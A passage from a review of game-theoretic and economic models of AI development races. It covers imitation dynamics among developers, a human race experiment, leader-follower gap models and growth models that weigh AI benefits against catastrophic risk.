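Han and colleagues then imagine a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. At each step, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where β measures how strongly developers respond to payoffs. With β = 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and someone who earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random, which modellers call a mutation.

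These models assume that mutations are extremely rare, which makes the calculation manageable. In this small-mutation limit, each new strategy spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) showed that the population then spends almost all its time in states where everyone plays the same strategy. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the reasoning to games between several populations, such as developers and users.

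A modeller then needs only the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. With two strategies, safe and unsafe, the long-run shares follow from a simple ratio:

time spent safe / time spent unsafe = chance that a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population / chance that an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe one.

These shares are the stationary distribution. In a large population, the strategy with the larger share is the one that earns more when half of its rivals are safe and half are unsafe. In the short race, a safe developer earns 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 150 × (1 − p) against a safe rival and 75 × (1 − p) against an unsafe one, for a total of 225 × (1 − p). The two strategies' totals are equal at p = 0.78, or in general at p = 1 − 1/(3s), and safe developers have the larger share above that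 threshold. Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe above a lower threshold, p = 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here.

For disaster probabilities between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would earn more if they all acted safely, but imitation leads them to act unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. At lower probabilities, they argue, safety rules would hold back worthwhile innovation, and at higher ones developers adopt safe practices anyway.

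| Race (s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, no detection) | All safe pays better than all unsafe if p is above | Imitation favours safe or conditionally safe play if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Short, two developers | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Short, five developers | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Long, two developers | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With five developers, the dilemma zone extends to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the race on networks and found much less unsafe play when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. On regular grids, where every developer had the same number of neighbours, the dilemma zone hardly changed.

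"Pays better" refers only to the developers' average earnings and excludes harm to the public. In one variant, a disaster also destroys the safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for short races stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to destroy.

### Long races and the advice to regulators

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care mainly about b and c. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn 2 × (1 − p), so safe pairs earn more when p is above 0.5. But conditionally safe developers already do well against unsafe ones when p is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation therefore produces more safety than would maximize developers' earnings. Han and colleagues argue that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range, for example by monitoring less.

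This advice depends on a questionable detail in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer that faces an unsafe rival acts unsafely from the second round on, yet the table gives it no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 0.5 and there would be no range in which to encourage risk-taking. The range also disappears in the variant where disasters are fully shared.

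The advice for short races is more robust, but monitoring as modelled has little effect in them. An unsafe developer that is caught loses one round's benefit, which is tiny compared with the prize, so the probability of detection does not appear in either threshold. Han reports from later work that stronger penalties, when applied to all unsafe development, reduce it in the dilemma zone but also suppress useful innovation where the risk is low. Punishing only developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe largely avoids this problem.

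### The time that drops out

If both takeover probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the stationary distribution would be the same, but the wait for each change in the population, which can already be very long, would be a thousand times longer.

Suppose p, an unsafe developer's risk of disaster, is 0.9, well above the dilemma zone, and every developer starts out unsafe. With Han and colleagues' parameters for a short race, a lone safe developer earns 1.8 per round, while its unsafe rivals earn about 7.7. If the only strategies are always safe and always unsafe, their formula gives the safe newcomer about one chance in a thousand of taking over. An unsafe newcomer in a safe population has practically no chance, so the long-run share of safe developers is almost exactly 100%. But on average about a thousand safe newcomers must appear before one takes over. If one appeared each year,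 the industry would stay unsafe for about a thousand years, with a 90% risk of disaster for every developer in every race.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, show that a successful takeover is fast if at least one strategy can resist newcomers once everyone has adopted it. If the two strategies tend to coexist, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the population, and according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) a takeover will practically never happen. Takeovers in the short race are fast, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a newcomer that succeeds.

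These models measure time both in rounds within a race and in steps at which developers imitate each other after comparing their average results over whole races. The term "short race" refers only to the number of rounds. Han notes that in his group's evolutionary models, players can change strategy only at the end of a generation. A developer in round 40 therefore cannot abandon its precautions because a rival is close to winning, unless its strategy already included that response.

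The third clock is the calendar, and there is no established way to convert the other two into calendar time. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), which studies the same imitation rule, measures time in single updates or in generations, where a generation is as many updates as there are players. Nobody has established how many updates the AI industry makes in a year. A regulator could therefore learn from such a model that a fine will eventually make developers safe, but not how many years that will take.

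### A race that happens once

The long-run share of safe developers has a clear meaning if there are many races. Han and colleagues write about supremacy in a particular domain, and developers who compete over translation software may well learn from an earlier contest over image recognition. The share could then settle over a series of races. But a race to build the first AGI might happen only once. Developers could not copy its winner beforehand, so they would enter it with the habits they already had.

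The disasters must also be survivable. In the model, a disaster wipes out a developer's earnings, and then the population races again. If a single disaster could end the game for everyone, the industry in the example with p = 0.9 would almost certainly end before it became safe.

One could read the stationary distribution more modestly, as a guide to which way competition pushes developers. At p = 0.6, it adds nothing to a one-shot game, in which being unsafe is already the better choice. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, the one-shot game has two equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe. Here the stationary distribution does add something, because it puts nearly all the weight on the unsafe equilibrium.

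Stafford and Trager (2022) object to the evolutionary approach in a footnote to *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on sharing technology to prevent races. They write that the framework of Han and colleagues assumes natural selection can weed out unsafe developers, rather than modeling developers' strategic choices. In their view, deploying a new technology always carries some risk, and failures hurt other players too.

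Evolutionary modellers reply that "selection" does not mean that unsafe companies die out. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) use fitness to describe social learning, in which people copy strategies that have worked for others. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add that good data on how different rules work do not yet exist, and that waiting for them would be unwise when AI is changing so fast. They regard evolutionary game theory as a reasonable substitute because it builds on widely accepted theories of how people and organisations behave.

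The reply answers part of the objection. Companies plausibly do often imitate each other, and in the dilemma zone imitation spreads unsafe practices rather than eliminating them. In the variant with shared disasters, one developer's failure can also hurt another. But the developers in the model still respond only to past results, whereas a laboratory that expects a rival to finish next year, or a regulator to tighten the rules, would act on that expectation now. This is a serious limitation for a race with no earlier rounds to learn from.

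### Following the shares over time

Replicator equations describe more of the path. They treat the population as infinitely large and track the share of each strategy continuously. A share grows if the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. If y is the share of safe developers and the only alternative is to be unsafe, then

rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × (payoff of safe − payoff of unsafe).

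For the short race with p = 0.9, the share of safe developers rises to 100% if it starts above about 14% and falls to zero if it starts below that. The stationary distribution for the same payoffs is almost entirely safe from any starting point, so it does not reflect the fall to zero in an industry that starts with 10% safe developers.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses replicator equations to study whether journalism can keep AI development safe without government rules. Users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, or follow one of two media outlets. One outlet investigates and charges for its advice, while the other is free and guesses at random. Developers choose whether to pay for safety.

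In one of their examples, the investigative outlet is right 90% of the time. Their payoffs imply three tipping points:

- Safe products earn developers more than unsafe ones only if over 62.5% of users follow the investigative outlet.
- Users do better by following it than by avoiding AI altogether only if over 30% of products are safe.
- If over 88% of products are safe, users do better still by adopting everything and not paying for advice.

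These thresholds produce a cycle. Users follow the good outlet, developers become safer, and users then stop paying for advice they no longer seem to need. Unsafe developers exploit them until the advice is worth paying for again. If half of the developers are safe at the start and users are evenly divided among their four options, the cycle continues indefinitely. If only 45% are safe at the start, the cycle never starts, because safe developers become too rare before enough users have turned to the good outlet. Eventually all the products are unsafe and nobody uses them.

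Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried 1,172,286 combinations of starting shares in a setting where safety cost less and advice cost more. The population collapsed in 38.6% of them. A long-run average would hide both the collapse and, where the cycle continues, the recurring periods when most products are unsafe.

In the simulations of a finite population, players occasionally tried new strategies, and even a population that began with no safe developers and no users recovered. A bad start then delays recovery rather than causing a permanent collapse, and the length of the delay depends on how often players try new strategies.

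Starting shares do not always affect the long-run outcome. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) describes a model of AI companies, users and regulators in which all 64 starting points led to the same uncooperative outcome when incentives were weak. Replicator equations also don't show how long the transition takes in calendar time, since doubling every payoff makes the population move twice as fast along the same path.

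### An experiment with human players

Until recently, no one had compared these models with people's behaviour in an actual race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported an online experiment in which pairs of participants played rival companies. Of the 471 people recruited, the analysis covered the choices of 338, in 172 pairs.

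In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a £2 prize, or the two split it if they tied. Anyone who won or tied risked losing all their earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

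| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. People played no more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

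The remaining findings are exploratory because they come from a later search for other patterns. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, but this association was weaker, and it was only marginally significant once the analysis accounted for the full recent history of the race.

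The finding in the title should be treated with caution. After a round in which both players had been safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That estimate was only just significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates went in the opposite direction. Players can get ahead in this race only by playing unsafe more often than their opponents, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it. Together, the measured factors explained little of the variation in people's choices.

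If the patterns hold up in a new experiment designed to test them, they would matter for the transition. Two companies facing the same rules could end up with very different safety records because one cut corners in the first month and the other responded. In the baseline model, only the conditionally safe strategy responds to the opponent's behavior, and it always begins safely. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy that begins unsafe and then copies the opponent. Their model fitted the data best when imitation responded weakly to payoffs and players chose a random strategy 5% of the time, far from the small-mutation limit. The experiment could not test imitation across races because each pair played only one.

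In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models in place of people. Models with similar overall shares of unsafe choices often responded quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. This work is also exploratory, and some models that could state the rules tracked the race poorly.

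## Models of the gap between leader and follower

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, a developer with a large lead can be careful and still win, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who had fallen behind took somewhat more risks. If safety depends on the gap between rivals, the danger changes as the gap widens or narrows. Economists have already modeled such gaps to study innovation.

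### Step-by-step innovation

In a model of step-by-step innovation, two firms share an industry, and the firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) used this setting in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* to ask whether competition is good for growth. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) simplified the model so that the firms are never more than one step apart, because whenever the leader innovates, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology.

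Suppose that each tied firm innovates at a rate of n a year and that a laggard catches up at a rate of m. Either firm can break a tie, so ties break at a rate of 2n. If p is the probability that the firms are tied, then

rate of change of p = m(1 − p) − 2np.

In the steady state the two flows cancel out, which gives

long-run share of time tied = m / (2n + m).

If p starts away from this long-run share, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of 2n + m. The long-run share and the speed of adjustment both depend on n and m, so a policy that changes the share nearly always changes the speed, and vice versa.

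Both papers analyse the steady state of an economy with many industries, where p is the share of industries that are tied. The frontier of AI is a single industry, so in that case p is the probability that it is tied.

### A race that starts with a tie

The original models contain no catastrophe, so this illustration adds one, using made-up numbers. Let n = 0.2 and m = 0.1 a year, so that the rivals are tied 20% of the time in the long run. Let the hazard rate be 4% a year when they are tied, because each is afraid of losing, and 1% when one is ahead. The long-run average hazard is then 1.6% a year, and assuming the steady state from the start gives a cumulative hazard of 0.080 over five years.

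If the race starts with a tie, the rivals spend about 2.5 of the first five years tied, rather than the one year implied by the steady-state share. The expected cumulative hazard is then about 0.124, and the probability of catastrophe is about 12% instead of 8%. If the race starts with one firm ahead, the steady-state figure is too high, since the true cumulative hazard is about 0.069. A full cycle from one tie to the next takes 12.5 years on average, so many races would end before the long-run share became a good approximation.

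Suppose a competition policy changes n, the rate at which tied firms innovate. The result depends on why ties are dangerous, so the table covers two cases. In the first, the hazard rate during a tie is fixed at 4%. In the second, it rises with n, as it would if the danger came from the speed of research. It is then 1% plus 15% of n, which is also 4% at n = 0.2. The figures in brackets assume the steady state holds from the start.

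| n | Long-run share of time tied | Speed of adjustment | Five-year cumulative hazard, fixed hazard in a tie | Five-year cumulative hazard, hazard in a tie rises with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.3 | 0.152 (0.100) | 0.101 (0.075) |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.124 (0.080) | 0.124 (0.080) |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.9 | 0.096 (0.067) | 0.142 (0.083) |

With a fixed hazard, faster innovation makes the race safer because one firm pulls ahead sooner. If the hazard rises with n, faster innovation makes the race more dangerous. The steady-state risk rises only from 0.075 to 0.083, while the risk in a race that starts with a tie rises from 0.101 to 0.142. In the long run, faster innovation makes ties more dangerous but also rarer, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In the first five years, the firms are still tied much of the time, so the effects do not cancel out.

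### Innovation after a change in competition

In the 2005 model, competition affects both rates. Tougher competition lowers the profits of tied firms, so they innovate more in order to escape the tie. Laggards innovate less, because drawing level now brings them less profit. For very patient firms, the rates are

n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − n,

where π is a leader's profit and h is the rate at which laggards catch up merely by copying. The strength of competition, Δ, is 0.5 if tied firms collude fully and 1 if they compete away all their profits. Aghion and colleagues show that innovation can first rise and then fall as competition gets tougher, because industries spend less and less time tied. In data on 17 UK industries from 1973 to 1994, they also found that technology gaps were larger on average where competition was stronger, as the model predicts.

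The formulas can also trace the effects of a reform over time. With π = 0.1 and h = 0.1, a reform that raises Δ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the long-run share of tied industries from 38% to 24% and raises the speed of adjustment from 0.75 to 0.94. Innovations per industry, including those that only bring a laggard level with the leader, fall from 0.350 to 0.341 a year. A steady-state comparison therefore shows the reform slowing innovation by about 3%.

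At first, however, the reform speeds innovation up. Research effort in these models depends only on the gap, so firms adjust their effort immediately, but 38% of industries are still tied on the day of the reform. Innovation jumps to 0.410 a year, 17% above its old rate, and takes about two years to fall back below that rate. This temporary rise would matter to a regulator worried about the pace of AI development, especially if the leading laboratories were close together when the reform began.

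Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, showed that lower interest rates can make leaders increase their investment more than followers do, which concentrates markets and slows productivity growth. Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023), in *A Comment on "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"*, checked the paper's calculated path to the new steady state and found that it had an error in the time scale and omitted terms for the changing mix of industries. With both corrected, the same fall in interest rates produced a large productivity boom lasting about 20 years, and the average gap between leaders and followers grew much more slowly. The main theoretical result about the long run still held, but it would have been a poor guide to the first two decades.

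### Gaps in models of AI races

Few models of AI races combine a changing gap with a choice of safety. Tsoy leaves unequal firms to future work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes both a leader and a choice between racing and a moratorium, but the size of the lead is fixed. If both players pause, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−lead / uncertainty)).

It is 73% when the lead equals the uncertainty about the technology and 88% when the lead is twice as large. One can use the formula to compare close races with lopsided ones, but not to follow a close race as it becomes lopsided.

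*The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft, does let the gap change. Two laboratories choose how much to train in each period, and

next gap = (1 − μ) × current gap + laboratory 1's training − laboratory 2's training,

where μ is the share of the gap that imitation closes. If μ is 0.2 and the leader always trains 0.1 more than its rival, the gap settles at 0.5, and a fifth of the remaining distance disappears each period. The laboratories need not keep their training constant, though. With a fixed number of periods, one can work backward from the last and find their best choices at every gap and date, without assuming that the race ever reaches a steady state.

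In a one-period version, at least one of two tied laboratories always trains. The gain from a small training effort is proportional to the effort, while the cost is proportional to the effort squared, so a small enough effort always gains more than it costs. The draft describes how the gap changes, but it can't show how much danger results because it includes neither safety spending nor a catastrophe.

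*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to combining the two. In its model, a leading and a following country divide resources among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and safety knowledge is a separate quantity from capability. The model distinguishes today's gap from the stationary gap and includes the time the follower needs to catch up if the leader halts. A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond to a broken agreement. A follower that relies little on copying closes the gap faster, because copying closes only a share of the remaining gap each year, while the follower's own research continues at full strength as it approaches the leader.

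*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a risk of disaster to a race with a gap between leader and follower. The risk depends on how far the leader has gone past a safety threshold, not on the size of the gap.

### When a lead feeds itself

The two-position model always has a stable steady state, because the gap can't exceed one step and the laggard always has some chance of catching up. In the 2000 paper, Aghion and colleagues instead allow gaps of any size and consider perfect competition with very small innovations. Laggards then do almost no research, so they draw level only by copying, and the long-run share of tied industries approaches zero as copying gets harder.

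Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, asks whether the gap settles at all. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, with AGI that can fully replace human labour. A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that feeds itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance within a useful time. The model tracks these gaps:

- **Quality (x):** how capable the AI systems are.
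- **Deployment (z):** how widely the economy uses them.
- **Hardware:** how much computing capacity is available to run them.
- **Capital:** how much other equipment the economy has, which becomes a separate state variable if investment adjusts slowly.

All the gaps are logarithms, so a gap of zero means parity, and a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower. The leader begins with a temporary head start. After that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps in quality and deployment follow

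rate of change of x = ax + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + dz.

If the follower can copy the leader, a and d are negative, and each gap tends to close by itself. The other two numbers work against this. Wider deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ). Both gaps return to zero only if

a + d < 0 and ad > βρ.

Suppose a and d are both −0.2 and the two gaps are equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap shrinks at a rate of 10% a year (−0.2 + 0.1) and halves in about seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap grows at a rate of 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. Copying is equally effective in both cases, but in the second it is too slow to close the gaps. The gaps also grow if a is positive, which means that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

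In the stable case, the steady state is parity whatever the leader's head start was, so comparing steady states would show no difference between a head start of two years and one of three months. In the unstable case, parity is still a solution of the equations, but any lead moves the economies away from it.

Comparing steady states can then give absurd answers, as in Baumol's example of the declining city. Suppose the leader also had a permanent advantage that added 0.1 a year to the quality gap. When β and ρ are both 0.1, setting both rates of change to zero gives a steady-state quality gap of 0.67. When they are both 0.3, the leader's lead would grow without limit, but the same algebra gives a gap of −0.4, which would put the leader behind. Doubling its advantage would change that answer to −0.8.

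### Hardware and capital

Sytsma divides the model into four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how fast capital adjusts. In the table, e is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself (normally negative), and μ is now how strongly higher income leads to more hardware.

| Hardware | Capital | Main condition for the gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Fast | a + d < 0 and ad > βρ |
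| Scarce | Fast | a + e + μ < 0 and a(e + μ) > βμ |
| Plentiful | Slow | Same as for plentiful hardware and fast capital |
| Scarce | Slow | The gaps in quality, hardware and capital must be stable together |

Capital that adjusts slowly delays the growth of the income gap between leader and follower, but cannot stop it if their AI quality and deployment are already diverging. A hardware shortage can stop the gap from growing, because the leader cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. However, the shortage can also protect the leader's position if the leader turns its higher income into new chips faster than the follower can.

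One of Sytsma's examples, meant to represent a stable gap, sets a, d and e at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With scarce hardware and fast capital, a(e + μ) is 0.015, which is greater than βμ at 0.010, so the gap closes in the long run. If hardware became plentiful and nothing else changed, ad would be 0.0225, which is less than βρ at 0.08, so the gap would grow. A lead that seemed harmless during a chip shortage could therefore start to widen when the shortage ended. In Sytsma's simulations, economies can move between these cases, so the result of a stability test done today may not hold in five years.

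### The simulations

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. About a fifth of the runs were stable. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

The length of the head start hardly affected the share of stable runs, as expected from the equations, in which stability does not depend on the starting point. It did affect how far the gap widened in the other runs. With fast capital, 46% of runs reached the 100-fold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one.

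These percentages depend heavily on the range for a, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. The range alone means that a is positive, so that AI speeds up its own improvement, in about 62% of the draws. Sytsma based the upper end on estimates of how much automated research could accelerate software progress, then assumed that half of this progress matters for quality and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, all but 82 had a positive a. The gap reached that size in roughly 78% of the runs with a positive a and 5% of the others.

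In the unstable runs that stayed below a 100-fold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These runs had no stable steady state, but for two decades many of them might have looked much like a race in which the follower was slowly catching up. Whether a gap eventually settles is therefore a separate question from how large it becomes within a period that matters to policy.

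The extreme results also depend on the model being linear. The model measures gaps as logarithms, so a 5-fold lead whose logarithm doubles every seven years becomes 25-fold after seven years and 625-fold after fourteen. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The system would then have a stable steady state, though one far from parity.

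### Acting before the gap grows

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and investment. "Ecosystem containment" limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows the share of runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap but had not by year 20.

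| Policy | Strength | AI speeds up its own improvement | No such self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Medium-strength denial lowers *a* by 0.04. If *a* starts at 0.3, it falls only to 0.26, so AI still speeds up its own improvement and the gap keeps growing. Without self-improvement, the same policy may weaken the feedback enough for copying to outweigh it. However, the figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs, and a run counts as a success even if the gap would reach 100-fold in year 21.

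Acting earlier generally helped, most clearly when AI was improving itself. With self-improvement, strong denial that began early prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in about a quarter of runs, but its success rate fell quickly if the gap was already wider when it began. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, while weaker denial became less effective the later it began.

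A simplified calculation shows why a policy to slow the widening of the income gap achieves less the later it begins. Suppose that the logarithm of the income ratio between leader and follower grows at 20% a year and that the policy cuts this to 15%. If the policy begins when the leader is 1.5 times as rich, it delays the point at which the leader is 100 times as rich by about four years. If it begins at a 5-fold gap, the delay is less than two years, and at a 50-fold gap it is about three months. The delay shrinks because a later start leaves less growth to slow before the gap reaches 100-fold.

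### Adding danger to the gap

Sytsma assumes that AGI systems do what their operators intend and that nobody misuses or loses control of them. The model therefore has no hazard rate, and a smaller gap counts as a success only for the follower. Denial might even increase the danger if it keeps two rivals close for longer.

Suppose the annual hazard rate of catastrophe is 1% + 3% × e^(−gap), so it is 4% at parity and approaches 1% as the lead grows. Let the gap start at 0.5, which puts the leader about 65% ahead. If the gap shrinks at 10% a year, the probability of catastrophe within 20 years is about 50%. If it grows at 10% a year, the probability is about 31%. Using only the long-run hazard rates, 4% and 1%, would give 55% and 18%, which overstates the difference between the two races.

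In this example, the race with a stable steady state is more dangerous. The ranking would reverse if the hazard rose with the lead, for instance because a developer far ahead had nobody to check its work.

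## Growth models with catastrophic risk

In growth models with catastrophic risk, a single decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, chooses for a whole society. The planner weighs higher consumption against a greater chance that everyone dies. These models leave out the rivalry that drives most of the risk-taking in the models described so far, but the planner may still accept some danger.

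### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simplest version, which Jones (2023) set out in a working paper of the same name, the planner chooses only how many years, T, to run an advanced AI before shutting it down for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and the hazard rate is δ. After the shutdown, both growth and danger stop. The planner therefore maximizes

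e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the yearly welfare of someone who consumes c. Being dead counts as zero.

Running the AI a little longer brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The planner stops when the loss equals the gain, which gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

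The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. This value rises as people get richer, since extra consumption then matters less to them.

Jones sets g at 10%, a generous assumption about how useful AI could be, and δ at 1%, a figure he calls made up. The planner then runs the AI until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

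| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption at shutdown | Years of AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on for any of these values of γ.

The first two rows differ so much because, when γ is above 1, welfare can't exceed a fixed maximum however much people consume. With γ = 2, today's welfare is 6 on Jones's scale and the maximum is 7. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth, which isn't worth a large risk of losing the 6.

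Jones's second model replaces the annual hazard with a one-off risk of extinction on the day society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept in exchange for each of three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
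| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because the ceiling on yearly welfare does not limit the gain from living more years. A person who lives for 200 years instead of 100 has twice as many years of welfare.

Jones calls the simple model "essentially static" because all the growth and risk arrive at once. This simplification does not change the choice of T. If growth and risk instead unfolded year by year, the planner would compare the same loss with the same gain at every moment and would stop at the same level of consumption.

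The constant hazard rate is a more serious limitation. Suppose δ is 2% now but ten years of safety research would halve it. A planner with γ = 1 should then wait ten years and run the AI for the next 40, but the model implies that the planner should never run it. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and his follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, examines safety spending. Models of deployment timing cover waiting to learn how harmful a technology is.

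### State risk and step risk

In Jones's model, the planner can always reduce the hazard rate to zero by turning off the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in the December 2025 version of their paper because, if any existing technology is dangerous, a society that stops developing new ones remains exposed to that danger.

Their argument depends on the difference between state risk and step risk. State risk is the risk society bears for each unit of time it spends at a given level of technology. A nuclear arsenal that could be launched by mistake poses a state risk, because each year brings another chance of a mistake. Step risk is the risk society bears for each advance in technology. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. They call step risk "transition risk", but a transition path can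 contain both kinds, as it does in some models of a finite takeoff.

The danger in Jones's simple model is a step risk, which depends on how much the economy grows rather than how long that growth takes. If the growth rate and the hazard rate both double, the economy reaches any given level of consumption in half the time, with the same overall risk of catastrophe along the way.

### Why faster progress can lower risk

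Suppose that all risk is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The usual way to find the cumulative hazard is to add up the hazard rate over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up over levels of technology instead. If technology advances at a certain speed, it spends dA/speed years in a small range dA, so

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA.

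Society has to pass through every level, whether quickly or slowly. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard rate there, so it lowers the total hazard, provided that the total was finite at the slower speed.

In an invented example, technology passes through three levels with hazard rates of 0.5%, 2% and 0.5% a year, and is perfectly safe after that. A slow society spends 20 years at each level and a fast one spends 10.

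| Years from the start | Chance of catastrophe so far, slow | Chance of catastrophe so far, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 22% |
| 30 | 26% | 26% |
| 40 | 39% | 26% |
| 60 | 45% | 26% |

The fast society is much safer in the end, but it has the worse record between years 10 and 30. Someone comparing the two after 20 years would conclude that speed more than doubles the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own criterion is whether humanity ever suffers a catastrophe, but they accept this result and note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

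Stagnation is the worst choice by that criterion, because a society that stayed at the first level forever would face a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

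If the hazard rate never falls far enough for survival to be possible, a temporary acceleration has no long-run effect. A permanent acceleration may still help, because it can make an infinite cumulative hazard finite.

### When faster progress raises risk

The argument holds only if all the technologies that affect the hazard, including the protective ones, speed up together. If AI capability advances twice as fast while the methods for controlling it improve at their old pace, society reaches each level of capability with less protection than it would have had.

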